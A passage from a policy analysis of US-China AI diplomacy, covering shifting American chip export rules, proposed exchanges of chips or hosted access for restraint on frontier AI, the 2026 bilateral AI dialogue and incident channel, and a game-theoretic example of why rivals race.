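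A smaller B has a better option, which is to get access from both American and Chinese companies. If one supplier cut it off, B could turn to the other, which might welcome the extra business. B would then be protected against withdrawal even if neither supplier cared about its promises. But Dennis and colleagues warn that a provider may require a recipient to use only its own cloud services, which would remove this protection. Either supplier might also overlook a breach by B to avoid losing it to the other.

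### Where governments stood in late 2026

The United States has changed its chip export policy too often for future sales to be a dependable concession. It began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In April 2025, the Trump administration blocked the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the existing limits. The administration reversed that decision within months, and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. That December, Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25 percent.

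Washington was therefore willing to bargain over chips, but not in return for limits on Chinese AI. It sought revenue, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also linked the H20 reversal to a trade deal over rare earth magnets. A Chinese official asked to give up domestic AI development in return for American chips could point out that the supply had stopped and restarted within a year.

Other countries have seen similar reversals. In its last days, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups with different access to advanced chips. A week before the rule was due to take effect, Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that Trump's officials intended to repeal it, and the officials soon announced that they would.

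CNAS (2025) recommended a milder exchange. The United States would help other countries get useful AI applications so that they wanted less frontier computing capacity of their own. It would also keep developing secure data centers with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, under safeguards meant to keep them from overtaking the United States. These partners would get computing power and accept limits on it, which resembles a restraint deal, but they would not promise to forgo frontier AI.

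In May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to open a dialogue on AI between the US and Chinese governments, TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. At their Washington summit in September, the two leaders agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and scheduled talks for November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. They also extended their trade truce by two months beyond November 10.

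Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman who wanted exchanges to be respectful, fair and reciprocal, and the United Nations to have a central role. In November, Bessent said the new dialogue had begun and that he expected the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents and exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

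These announcements describe cooperation against shared dangers and offer neither country anything in return for forgoing frontier AI. Neither side could gain much by taking the other's reports and withholding its own, since the other could then stop reporting too. Reporting still carries some risk, because an account of an accident may reveal what a system can do. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well the two governments protected sensitive information. The governments would also need domestic rules requiring companies to report incidents to them first.

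Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told AFP that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere for AI talks. That may be sensible for an incident channel, which could otherwise collapse over a trade dispute. But to offer chips in return for restraint, negotiators would eventually have to discuss the two subjects together.

### Too early, or soon too late?

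Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations currently allow. According to VOA, he argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Trump has also made clear that he does not want to share the American lead.

In the running example, such a difference in expectations can prevent a deal even if both sides trust each other. B is confident of catching up, so it wants 0.389 per period. As in the American gamble on Iran's weakness, A does better to refuse if it sees more than a 30 percent chance that B will fail to catch up. Safeguards against pocketing and withdrawal would not help, because the two governments disagree about what B is giving up. Exchanging test results might narrow that disagreement, though each side would have reason to make its own systems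 look better than they are.

A also has practical reasons to wait before giving B chips or money. O'Keefe says it is not yet known whether governments can monitor and enforce an AI agreement at an acceptable cost. If A handed them over before it could check on B's training, it could not tell whether B was keeping its promise.

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, but they think delay will make any agreement harder. Chips will spread to more places, governments may build secret facilities, and nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous system. They want countries to stop before such a system exists, because afterwards inspectors would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones.

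Commitment problems are another reason for acting early. B will spend up to 2.7 on building its own system if it expects to keep a share of 0.2 after losing the race, and up to 4.5 if it expects A's lead to become decisive and leave it with nothing. A government that tells its rivals it will make an offer only after it has won therefore gives them more reason to race.

The United States could begin by offering China hosted access, older models and shared testing, without frontier chips or large payments, and ask China to declare its large data centers in return. This offer would give China little help in building its own system, but it would not stop China from developing frontier AI. It could give each government a record of the other's conduct before either had to risk its position in the race, but only if the next American administration also kept to the terms.
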